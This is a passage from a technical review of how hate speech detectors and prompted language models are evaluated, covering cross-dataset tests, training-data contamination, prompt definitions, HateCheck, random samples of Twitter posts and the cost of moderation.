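Another explanation is that many of the held-out posts are borderline cases. In a HateXplain split built with RoBERTa, the test region lay between the areas for hateful and normal posts. F1 there was 0.47 on hateful posts, 0.38 on normal ones and 0.12 on offensive ones. HateXplain's annotators often disagreed about these distinctions, and a detector can't do well on posts whose labels are close to arbitrary. Accuracy on validation posts was also about 5 points higher for most of the closest splits than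 for the random split, which would be expected if the closest splits had moved the hardest posts out of training. Having new annotators relabel a few hundred held-out posts would show how much of the drop in F1 is due to doubtful labels.

Züfle and colleagues describe the result as a worst case and warn against treating it as a forecast of performance on real platforms. The split is most useful for comparing detectors, as long as nobody tunes the detectors' cut-offs on the held-out posts.

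### From one dataset of implicit hate to others

Cheremetiev and colleagues held out a style of hate and also tested on other datasets. They removed explicitly hateful tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus instead of labelling them non-hateful, which left 5,460 implicitly hateful tweets and 13,206 non-hateful ones. They trained on these tweets and tested on DynaHate, SBIC (social media posts labelled for offensiveness and social bias) and ToxiGen (machine-written statements about 13 minorities).

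They used embedding models, which are trained to turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion parameters and is based on the language model Mistral. LAHN is an earlier detector built on RoBERTa. All scores are macro-F1, and the shares of hateful texts are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Detector trained on implicit hate | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
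|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Jasper, 2 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| NV-Embed, only the final classifier trained | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Share hateful | 29% | 54% | 54% | about 40% |

LAHN and the fine-tuned NV-Embed score almost the same on the corpus they were trained on, but NV-Embed leads by 13 to 23 points on the others. Class mix can't explain NV-Embed's high scores, because the three new datasets are close to balanced and random flagging would score at most about 0.50, roughly what LAHN gets on DynaHate. Some of LAHN's deficit could still come from its cut-off, since only 29% of the tweets it was trained on were hateful.

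Most of NV-Embed's advantage seems to come from its earlier training. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, because Qwen3-8B is slightly larger and does much worse. NV-Embed beats LAHN on all three new datasets even when its internal representations stay fixed and only a small classifier on top learns from the hate speech data. Cheremetiev and colleagues looked for the test datasets in the embedding models' published training details and found no mention of them. This is reassuring, but searching the training texts themselves would be a stronger check.

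It is hard to say how much of this is transfer between styles, because SBIC and DynaHate contain explicit as well as implicit hate, and SBIC's positive class consists of offensive posts in general. Researchers could find out by measuring recall separately for posts with and without slurs. For DynaHate, they could use the same slur rule as Zhao and colleagues.

*HatePrototypes* (2025) describes a detector that uses fixed representations even more simply, comparing a post with a prototype of each class, a typical representation built from as few as 50 examples. The method considerably improved performance on other datasets without lowering it on the original one. However, if the examples come from the test dataset or the held-out style, this is an adapted test.

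### Holding out a targeted group

The NV-Embed detector's errors suggest that its output also depends on which group a post mentions. It tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful ones about the American far right. When Cheremetiev and colleagues gave it the same short insult aimed at different groups, it assigned "hateful" a probability of 0.69 for Jews, 0.53 for white people and 0.41 for an unspecified "they".

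Researchers can test this by leaving hate against one group out of training. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) used several datasets labelled by targeted group and found that detectors trained on hate against particular groups struggled with hate against others. The kind of identity, such as gender and sexuality or race and ethnicity, seemed to affect the language more than the group's relative social power did. Many of the words associated with hate against a group referred to stereotypes, past oppression or current movements specific to that group, which a detector can hardly learn from hate against other groups. Xi and Singh (2024) likewise report that current detectors fail on groups missing from the training data.

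Toraman and colleagues, whose data came from a single project, found that detectors lost little performance when the subject of the hate changed. Their result seems to conflict with these findings, but if hate against each group comes mainly from a different dataset, splitting the data by group also changes the annotators and the definition of hate speech.

Researchers must also decide whether to keep non-hateful posts about the held-out group in training, and the choice can change which errors a detector makes. If they remove hate against Muslims but keep the non-hateful posts about Muslims, the word "Muslim" appears only in non-hateful training posts. The detector may then learn to treat the word as a sign that a post is not hateful, and so miss hate against Muslims. If they remove the non-hateful posts as well, the detector learns nothing about the word and has to rely on the rest of the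 sentence. This second version is closer to what happens when a group becomes a target for the first time. In either case, the test set needs non-hateful posts about the group, or a detector could score perfectly by flagging every mention of it.

Adding training data that covers a held-out group may be enough to raise a low score on that group. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, studied which topics detectors capture best in implicit hate and found that combining datasets with better coverage of topics outside the original domain made detection more reliable. Before crediting a new training method with better transfer to an unseen group, researchers should therefore compare it with an ordinary detector whose training data includes some hate against that group.

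## Testing prompted language models on datasets they were not trained for

Researchers can list the posts used to fine-tune a detector and keep the test dataset separate. They can't do this for most prompted language models, which were trained on a large part of the public web. Many hate speech datasets had already been online for years when these models were trained, often as plain files with a label beside each post. Calling a dataset "held out" for such a model may mean only that nobody deliberately trained the model on the dataset's labels.

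### Seen texts and seen labels

*From Specialization to Generalization*, an August 2026 study of instruction-tuned models, distinguishes text contamination, where a model's training data included a dataset's posts, from text-label contamination, where it included the labels too. The study considers text contamination highly likely for datasets drawn from Twitter and other public platforms. This probably does limited harm, because the model hasn't seen the labels that annotators gave the posts. But a model that has memorised the labels can score well without being able to judge a new post.

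| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the posts | Seen texts, and labels stored beside them | Reworded or cleaned copies; most companies don't publish their training data |
| Give the model the start of a post and compare its continuation with the original | Seen texts | Posts it has seen but can't recite; hateful posts it refuses to complete |
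| Show it several rows of the dataset file and ask for the next label | Seen labels | Little by itself, because a good detector would also get most labels right |
| See whether it repeats published labels that new annotators unanimously reject | Seen labels | Memorised labels that happen to be correct |
| Test it on newly written and newly labelled posts | Whether the old score depended on memory | A difference in difficulty between the old and new posts |

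*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that help check whether GPT-5 mini had memorised HateBenchSet's labels. The researchers had the model label the dataset's machine-written texts, then labelled 900 newly generated texts by hand to compare with its answers. Its recall on hateful texts was 0.918 on the old dataset and 0.919 on the new sample. The new labels can't have been in its training data, so memorisation probably explains little of its recall on the old texts. F1 fell from 0.865 to 0.846, but by the printed counts only about 26% of the new texts were hateful, compared with 46% of the old ones, and a smaller share of hateful texts tends by itself to lower precision.

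A suspiciously high score is weaker evidence of contamination. In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and Jaidka (2023) trained small classifiers on the representations of posts inside two early open models, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B. They reported best cross-dataset F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00 on nine datasets, and suspected that OLID and two related datasets had been in the models' pretraining data.

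That may be true, but scores were also above 0.99 on most of the datasets the researchers did not suspect. Another possible cause is the input format, which had fields for an instruction, the post and the answer. The paper doesn't say whether the answer field was empty when the researchers extracted the representations. If it contained "hateful" or "neutral", the classifiers only had to recover the label from the input. The fine-tuned versions had also been trained on 1,000 posts from each of the nine datasets, so no dataset was held out for them.

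*From Specialization to Generalization* argues that contamination can't affect its comparisons between trained and untrained versions of one model, because they all start from the same base. This is only partly convincing. If the base model has memorised labels, its score before training is already too high, and training it to answer similar questions might make those labels easier to retrieve. The paper expresses confidence that one of its test sets is free of label contamination, because the organisers supplied it privately, but that set tests rewriting toxic text rather than detecting it.

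### With the definition in the prompt

When the prompt includes a dataset's definition of hate, the score depends on whether the model can apply a written rule as well as on whether it recognises hostility. The model no longer has to infer which rule the annotators used.

GPT-5 mini's results in *From Specialization to Generalization* show how much a missing definition can matter. The study gave the model no definitions or guidelines, because they weren't available for many of its datasets. GPT-5 mini averaged an F1 of 0.35 on HatEval's two follow-up tasks, one of which asks whether a hateful tweet is targeted. A much smaller model, whose training data included HatEval's labels, scored 0.80. In HatEval, a tweet is targeted only if it attacks an individual, while in HASOC, a similar dataset, attacks on groups also count. The question would not have specified which rule to use, so GPT-5 mini's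 low score is poor evidence that it misunderstood the tweets.

To test whether a model is applying the wrong definition of hate or failing to recognize hateful posts, researchers can run it on each dataset with three prompts: one with no definition, one with that dataset's own definition, and one with another dataset's definition. The most informative posts are those the definitions classify differently, such as insults to white people, which can count as hate in HateXplain but not in DynaHate. A model that follows definitions should change its answers on these posts and keep its other answers the same. If it still misses openly hateful posts when given the dataset's own definition, and the labels follow that definition, it is more likely failing to recognize hate.

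The evidence on how well models respond to definitions is mixed. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) built definitions from interchangeable parts and found that changing the parts could substantially alter a model's answers. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) found much less sensitivity when it tested four models with ten prompts on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences. The prompts differed in length, definition, rating scale and answer format, but each model's answers were almost perfectly consistent across them, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9.

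The choice of sentences may explain the difference. If most of the 1,000 were as blunt as those in Fasching and Lelkes's main experiment, nearly any definition would have given the same answer. Overall agreement could then be high even if answers changed often on the few borderline cases, where datasets disagree.

Definitions can also give a model a shortcut during training. If every HatEval post comes with the same paragraph of guidelines, the paragraph identifies the dataset, and the model can learn patterns specific to HatEval without using what the guidelines say. *From Specialization to Generalization* suggests paraphrasing the guidelines to prevent this. When a model is tested without training, the risk is that a team tries ten definitions and reports only the one with the best test score.

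### The cut-off inside a yes or no

Before a language model answers "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "yes" gets 0.30 and "no" gets 0.60, the score for "yes" is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. A program that always takes the likelier answer uses a cut-off of 0.5 on this score, without any check that 0.5 suits the dataset. Texts with scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both come out as "no". Rewording the question can shift all the scores, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off.

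A set of yes/no answers gives one precision and one recall, but average precision can't be calculated from it because the answers don't rank the examples. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had only yes/no answers from GPT-5.1, so it reports average precision for fine-tuned detectors but only precision and recall for GPT-5.1. Readers therefore can't compare them over all cut-offs.

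One way to recover a score is to use the model's token probabilities, if its developer reveals them. *xList-Hate* also uses them when a model refuses to answer or ignores the required format. It adds the opening of the expected answer to the model's output and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Otherwise, the texts the model failed to classify would drop out of the test or count as errors, which matters most for small models. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a model with 0.6 billion parameters often scored below chance because it frequently gave neither answer.

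If probabilities aren't available, researchers can ask the same question many times with random sampling switched on and count the "yes" answers, which takes many queries per text. They can also ask for a grade from 1 to 10, which takes only one query but is coarse, and a cut-off can't separate texts that have the same grade. When Fasching and Lelkes asked for grades, the middle half of Mistral Large's grades on nearly a million hateful sentences spanned a single step of the scale.

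Even when models give probabilities, researchers have to choose how to turn them into labels. Dang and colleagues collected probabilities from four open models for 240,647 web texts. Labelling a text hateful if at least two models classified it that way gave 4,717 hateful texts. Averaging the probabilities gave 3,994, and a rule learned from human-labelled datasets gave 3,122. The first count is 51% higher than the last, although all three come from the same model outputs. A small Llama model had a pooled F1 of 0.63 when trained on the learned rule's labels, compared with about 0.57 when trained on either of the other two sets. The learned rule also weighs the four models differently, so the gain may not be due entirely to the cut-off.

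### Seven moderation systems, the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes asked whether it matters which system a platform chooses. They compared OpenAI's and Mistral's dedicated moderation services, four prompted models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. The results describe the systems of 2024 and early 2025, which are now old.

The researchers built the test sentences from templates, combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful statements and, in most cases, a further phrase inciting hostility. This gave 958,500 hateful sentences. They also added about 379,000 positive and neutral ones. Every group appears with the same statements, so differences between groups can't come from the wording around them.

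On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. The table shows average scores for two groups from the six systems for which the paper gives both figures.

| System | Sentences about Christians | The same sentences about "woke people" |
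|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The moderation services return a confidence, the prompted models a grade for severity and Perspective a toxicity score. A mild insult that is certainly hateful should get a high confidence and a low grade. The services also have different cut-offs, which Fasching and Lelkes inferred to be about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. A gap between two average scores therefore doesn't show how often the systems would make different decisions. The share of sentences on which each pair of systems disagreed would be easier to interpret.

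Some of the disagreement is also about the definition of hate speech, which the researchers deliberately left out of the prompt. Most definitions protect religion but not political attitudes, so the large drop in OpenAI's scores between the two columns could reflect a narrower definition rather than a failure to detect hostility. The list of groups also includes Nazis, anti-vaxxers and graduate students.

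The positive sentences give clearer evidence of a difference in method. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03 on average. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's service relies heavily on the name of the group, while OpenAI's relies more on what is said about the group. Whether to flag praise of the Klan again depends on the definition of hate speech, but Mistral's service also scored praise of blind people and white-collar workers above 0.1 on average, and no ordinary definition would count that praise as hateful.

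The prompted models' cut-offs also seemed to vary by group. Fasching and Lelkes compared each model's grade with its separate decision to flag a sentence. For some slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything, which gave an estimated cut-off close to zero. But if a model flags nearly every sentence, the data can't show where its cut-off lies. Fasching and Lelkes also prompted the models for a hate speech grade and then for whether the text "needs flagging", and a model could reasonably flag a slur or a threat without grading it as extreme hate.

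### Ten questions instead of one

*xList-Hate*, published in February 2026, asks the model ten narrow yes/no questions about a text, each in a separate prompt, instead of asking whether the text is hateful. The questions cover whether the text targets a protected group, is hostile, uses a slur, dehumanises, blames a group for social problems, calls for exclusion, threatens harm, or incites violence, whether the speaker endorses its content, and whether members of the group would see it as harmful.

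A decision tree then combines the ten answers. It checks one answer, uses the result to choose which to check next, and repeats this until it reaches an end point. The score is the share of training posts at that end point that annotators labelled hateful. The model's answers stay fixed, and the tree learns from a particular dataset's labels how much weight to give each one. Errors are easier to trace because a reader can see whether the model missed a threat or the tree gave it too little weight.

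The study tested eight open models on five datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the proportion of hateful texts, and AUC does not depend on a cut-off. Each score in the table is an average over the four datasets that did not supply the training labels. The direct question uses no training labels, so its averages, calculated from the printed scores, differ between rows only because the test datasets differ.

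| Training labels from | Mistral 24B: direct question | Mistral 24B: ten questions | Mistral 24B: fine-tuned | Gemma 3 27B: direct question | Gemma 3 27B: ten questions | Gemma 3 27B: fine-tuned | RoBERTa: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Stormfront forum | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

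The ten questions beat the direct question by 8 to 11 points for these two models. But each of the ten prompts also included an explanation and a few worked examples, which the direct question lacked, and the tree was trained on thousands of labels. A direct question with a full definition and examples would be a fairer comparison and would need one call to the model instead of ten.

The claim that the checklist "consistently improves cross-dataset robustness" compared with fine-tuning depends on a relative measure, AUC on the other dataset divided by AUC on the training dataset. Like the fall from the diagonal, this measure can favour the worse detector. After training on Measuring Hate Speech labels, the smallest Llama model's checklist version has an AUC of 0.64 on that dataset and 0.68 on the others, while its fine-tuned version has 0.89 and 0.85. The checklist version still has the higher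 relative score, 108% to 99%.

A DeBERTa model has the highest relative score in the study, 194%, but its AUC is only 0.15 on its own dataset and 0.29 elsewhere. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the model usually ranks negative examples above positive ones, perhaps because someone swapped the labels.

On plain AUC, fine-tuning scores higher than the checklist in 16 of the 24 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets, including all eight that used training labels from Measuring Hate Speech. The checklist does better when the training data is narrower, and it avoids sharp drops like Mistral's to 0.66. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a team with a small or unusual labelled dataset.

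### Prompted and fine-tuned models on the same datasets

*From Specialization to Generalization* converted 36 English datasets into about 650,000 training examples in question-and-answer form and used them to train Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It then compared the resulting model, HIPPO, with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. HIPPO averages 0.70 over 17 tasks and GPT-5 mini 0.55, but HIPPO had been trained on the training part of every test dataset. The study also trained versions without the test dataset, and those make a better comparison. The scores below are macro-F1, except in the last row, which averages several kinds of score.

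| Task | Qwen3-4B, prompted | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Qwen3-4B trained on the other datasets | Qwen3-4B trained on all (HIPPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018 (misogyny) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| HASOC 2019 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HatEval | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| HateXplain, three classes | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| OffensEval 2020 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
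| Average of all 17 tasks | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The trained model's lead over GPT-5 mini shrinks from 15 points to 1 when the test dataset is left out of its training data. Each model scores higher on three of the six tasks shown. The trained model's largest lead is on HateXplain, where GPT-5 mini had to tell hateful posts from offensive ones without a definition. On HatEval, GPT-5 mini scores higher than even the model trained on HatEval's labels.

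The comparison still has weaknesses on both sides. The study removed duplicates within its training data but doesn't report checking that data for test posts. Several of HatEval's organisers also built the misogyny dataset, so the two datasets may be closely related. GPT-5 mini was tested with one unoptimised prompt and may have been trained on some of the labels. Stronger models have since appeared, so its scores aren't the upper limit for prompting.

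Becker and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On HateBenchSet, GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 0.865, and TweetHate, the best fine-tuned detector on that measure, had 0.864. GPT-5 mini's precision was lower, at 0.82 against 0.89. The printed figures imply that TweetHate found about 84% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the others, while GPT-5 mini found 92% and wrongly flagged 18%. Balanced accuracy is about 0.87 for both. GPT-5 mini may just have a lower hidden cut-off for labelling a text hateful, and only a graded score from it would show whether the two rank the texts equally well.

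## Hand-written test suites and random samples of real posts

Most of the tests described so far use research datasets, in which hate is far more common than on a platform. Researchers can also seldom tell from a low score which kind of mistake a detector makes. They can look for specific mistakes by writing short test cases that each check one skill, and they can find out how a detector would do in use by labeling posts drawn at random from a platform.

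### HateCheck

The 2020 suite *HateCheck* has 3,728 short English cases that test 29 functions, such as recognising a threat or a misspelled insult. The researchers chose the functions by reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

Eighteen functions cover ways of expressing hate. The other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it, such as counter-speech that quotes a hateful statement to condemn it, or a slur that members of the insulted group have reclaimed. The researchers generated most cases from templates by filling a blank with each of seven groups. Five annotators checked every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and all others from the same template.

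A BERT detector trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets had an overall accuracy of 63%, and one trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets had 60%. Two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, had 77% and 33%. Since 68.8% of the test cases are hateful, a program that flags everything would be more accurate than all of them except Perspective.

An overall score also depends on how many cases the researchers wrote for each function. The five misspelling functions make up 20% of the suite and reclaimed slurs make up 2%, but these shares don't reflect how often either occurs online. A detector could gain many points by handling misspellings better while still flagging every reclaimed slur.

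Even the score for a single function can be misleading. Perspective correctly labelled 96% of the hateful cases that use negation, but only 4% of the harmless ones. It flagged nearly everything in both groups, so the 96% does not show that it can handle negation. The table therefore gives each detector's balanced accuracy across a hateful function and a related harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

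| Hateful function | Harmless function | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | Harmless profanity | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Strong dislike of a group | Praise of a group | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Dehumanising a group | Quoting hate to condemn it | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Hate with a slur | Reclaimed slur | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
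| Hate with negation | Harmless negation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Three of the four detectors handled profanity well, but none did better than guessing on negation or reclaimed slurs.

The templates also make it easy to compare targeted groups. The BERT detector trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly classified 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% of the same cases about each of the other groups. The gap may come from the training labels, since Davidson and colleagues' annotators tended to label sexist slurs as merely offensive.

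Current language models get nearly all of HateCheck right, but some still miss hate against certain groups more often than hate against others. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese developers in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, and all four had a balanced accuracy between 0.95 and 0.97. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 points. When the models missed such a statement, they often explained it as personal dislike of an individual, though they had recognised the same sentence about another group as hate.

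Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps did not shrink significantly. It doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4 Preview missed more hate against immigrants than before. Its explanations sometimes cited that omission.

All four models were wrong on the same 26 cases. In 24 of them, the text abused individuals or unprotected groups, which HateCheck counts as not hateful, so the models' labels probably reflect a broader definition of hate. The suite has also been public for years, and its labels may have been in the models' training data. That could have raised their overall scores, but it doesn't explain why they treated women differently.

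*HateCheck* warns that good results have only "negative predictive power". Passing a test shows that a detector lacks one weakness, at least in short, simple sentences. The detector may still misread a sarcastic reply in a long argument.

### Training on the tests

A suite that shows where a detector fails also looks like good training material. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT detectors on tweets collected by either Davidson and colleagues or Founta and colleagues, and then on part of HateCheck. To test whether the detectors had learned anything general, the researchers held out one function at a time, then one targeted group, then one class of related functions, such as all those involving negation.

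Accuracy rose significantly on the held-out functions and groups. The gain for groups isn't surprising, since the training data contained the same sentences with other groups' names in them. Accuracy on the held-out classes did not change significantly. Training on one kind of negation seems to help with another, but training on threats and slurs doesn't seem to help with negation. Some of the gains could also have come from the detector flagging more cases as hateful, because most HateCheck cases are hateful.

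After the extra training, the detectors' macro-F1 on ordinary tweets fell significantly on both datasets. One harmless tweet about a scholarship had spaces between its letters. The detector gave it a 98% probability of being "not hateful" before the extra training and 1% afterwards. Every misspelled case in HateCheck is hateful, so the detector had apparently learned to treat odd spacing as a sign of hate. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave both classes equal weight in training, so a shifted cut-off is less likely to explain the whole drop.

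A follow-up, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), found that some models passed nearly every test in a suite but did badly on ordinary data. It advises against training on such suites for now.

### One day on Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, by contrast, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose posts at random. They took an archive of all 375 million tweets posted during one day in September 2022 and removed the retweets. They then drew 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral.

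On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

The team tested detectors available in August 2024: Perspective, up to five of the most downloaded open detectors for each language or country, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters each. They tested the same systems on merged research datasets and on HateCheck. For other languages they used *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

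Across all the systems, including weak ones, average precision had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The best systems for each language or country averaged about 20% on the random tweets and about 48% on the research datasets.

The language models' scores are less trustworthy than the others. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Only four scores are possible, so thousands of tweets must tie, and average precision depends on a fine ranking. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that trained detectors outperform prompted models.

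### How much of the fall comes from class mix

Like macro-F1, average precision depends on prevalence. A random ranking scores about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the random tweets. One English detector in the study scored 65.9% on HateCheck, which is worse than chance.

The table uses the detector from the earlier macro-F1 example, which finds 80% of hateful posts and lets 90% of the others pass. In the third column, the detector is assumed to answer only yes or no, and posts with the same answer are ranked in random order. In the last column, it is assumed to give graded scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for hateful posts and one for the rest.

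| Share hateful | Precision of its flags | Average precision, yes or no | Average precision, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (HateCheck) | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| 30% | 77% | 71% | 87% |
| 10% | 47% | 41% | 71% |
| 0.7% (random tweets) | 5% | 5% | 27% |

The detector is equally good in every row, yet its score falls by 70 points or more from top to bottom.

The next table gives rough estimates, also based on the bell-curve assumption, of what the real systems would score on the random tweets if they separated hateful cases from the rest as well as their HateCheck scores imply. The estimates use a hate prevalence of 0.7% for the average and 0.4% for English.

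| System | HateCheck | Expected on random tweets from class mix alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all systems | 87% | about 3% | 9% |
| Perspective, English | 95% | about 11% | 10% |
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate, English | 99% | about 40% | 4% |

For the average system, class mix alone could produce a larger fall than the one observed. The actual fall was smaller perhaps because HateCheck's harmless cases are meant to be hard, while most random tweets look nothing like hate. For Perspective in English, class mix accounts for almost exactly the observed fall. The RoBERTa detector had nearly perfect scores on HateCheck but ranked hateful tweets far worse than class mix can explain, so its HateCheck result was a poor guide to its performance on real posts.

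The fall from 40% on the research datasets is harder to judge, because the share of hate in the merged datasets isn't reported. If that share was 10%, we would expect a system that scored 40% there to score about 6% on the random tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that research datasets greatly overestimate how well detectors perform in practice. That is correct for anyone who has to act on a detector's flags, because precision is low whatever the cause. But the three averages don't show that detectors are worse at telling hate from other speech on Twitter than on research datasets.

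The prevalence of hate speech also affects comparisons between countries. Perspective scored 43% on Indian tweets and 10% on English ones. If it detected hate speech only as well in Indian tweets as in English ones, it would still score about 27% at India's higher prevalence, so roughly half of the gap may come from the difference in prevalence.

### What the detectors got wrong

Many of the false positives were offensive tweets. Of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country scored highest, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. In five of the twelve samples, including English and the United States, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the list. The detectors also gave high scores to neutral tweets that quoted hate speech, and to replies that might have been hateful but couldn't be judged without the rest of the conversation.

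The team then looked at the hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores. Political hate was over-represented among these missed tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and hate about gender in seven. Few research datasets cover political hate, but it made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. Some of these tweets may have been missed because definitions of hate differ, since many datasets don't treat a party's supporters as a protected group.

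Detection was better where the groups covered by research datasets more closely matched the groups that people attacked on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. This supports collecting data about neglected targets rather than more data about targets already covered. But twelve samples are very few. The study also measured performance by average precision, which rises with the prevalence of hate speech, so India's prevalence, the highest of the twelve, would have raised its score even without its good match.

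### Human review

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day as the first study, some of them chosen for their high engagement. This time the labels followed Twitter's policy of September 2022, and only 0.29% of the random tweets counted as hateful. Among German tweets, the share was 0.25%, down from 1.0% in the first study, probably largely because political groups no longer counted as targets. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

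The best average precision in each language ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French. In Nigeria, the best score was 5%, compared with 31% in the first study. The detector with that earlier score was trained on labels that followed guidelines similar to the first study's. The new sample also has only 51 hateful Nigerian tweets, so neither score is very reliable.

The newest model in the study was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Low precision is hard to avoid when hate is this rare. At this prevalence, a detector that found 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have a precision of 21%. The prompt also defined hate more broadly than the labels did, listing disability, age and caste as protected characteristics and including subtle negativity towards a group. Some of the tweets counted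 as false positives may therefore have fit the prompt's definition.

No detector was accurate enough to remove tweets automatically, but several ranked them well enough to help human moderators. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Moderators who read only those would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at random.

The study simulated this kind of review with three moderators reading each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour per moderator. Tweets with many early likes and replies moved up the list, because a few popular tweets account for most of the engagement with hate.

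| Goal, all eight languages | Moderators needed | Cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% |

The moderators Twitter reported having in 2023 would have prevented about 24.5% of the engagement, on average over six languages. Preventing 80% in English alone would cost about 1.3% of revenue. The study concludes that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits.

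This conclusion is plausible for English and German, but the simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before it spreads. Trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.50, so moderators would miss some hateful tweets and remove some harmless ones. The costs also cover only wages.

### What a random sample costs

Random samples are rare because they are expensive to label. The table shows how many posts a team must label, on average, to find 200 hateful ones.

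| Share hateful | Posts to label | Labels, with three annotators per post |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (HatEval, English) | 476 | 1,400 |
| 0.7% (first study's average) | 28,600 | 86,000 |
| 0.29% (Twitter's policy, average) | 69,000 | 207,000 |
| 0.19% (Twitter's policy, English) | 105,000 | 316,000 |

The number of hateful posts in a random sample varies by chance, so if 0.7% of posts are hateful, a team should plan to sample about 32,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least 200. If annotators work at the speed assumed for moderators and earn $20 an hour, the 86,000 labels cost about $17,000, which a platform can afford but many university groups would find difficult.

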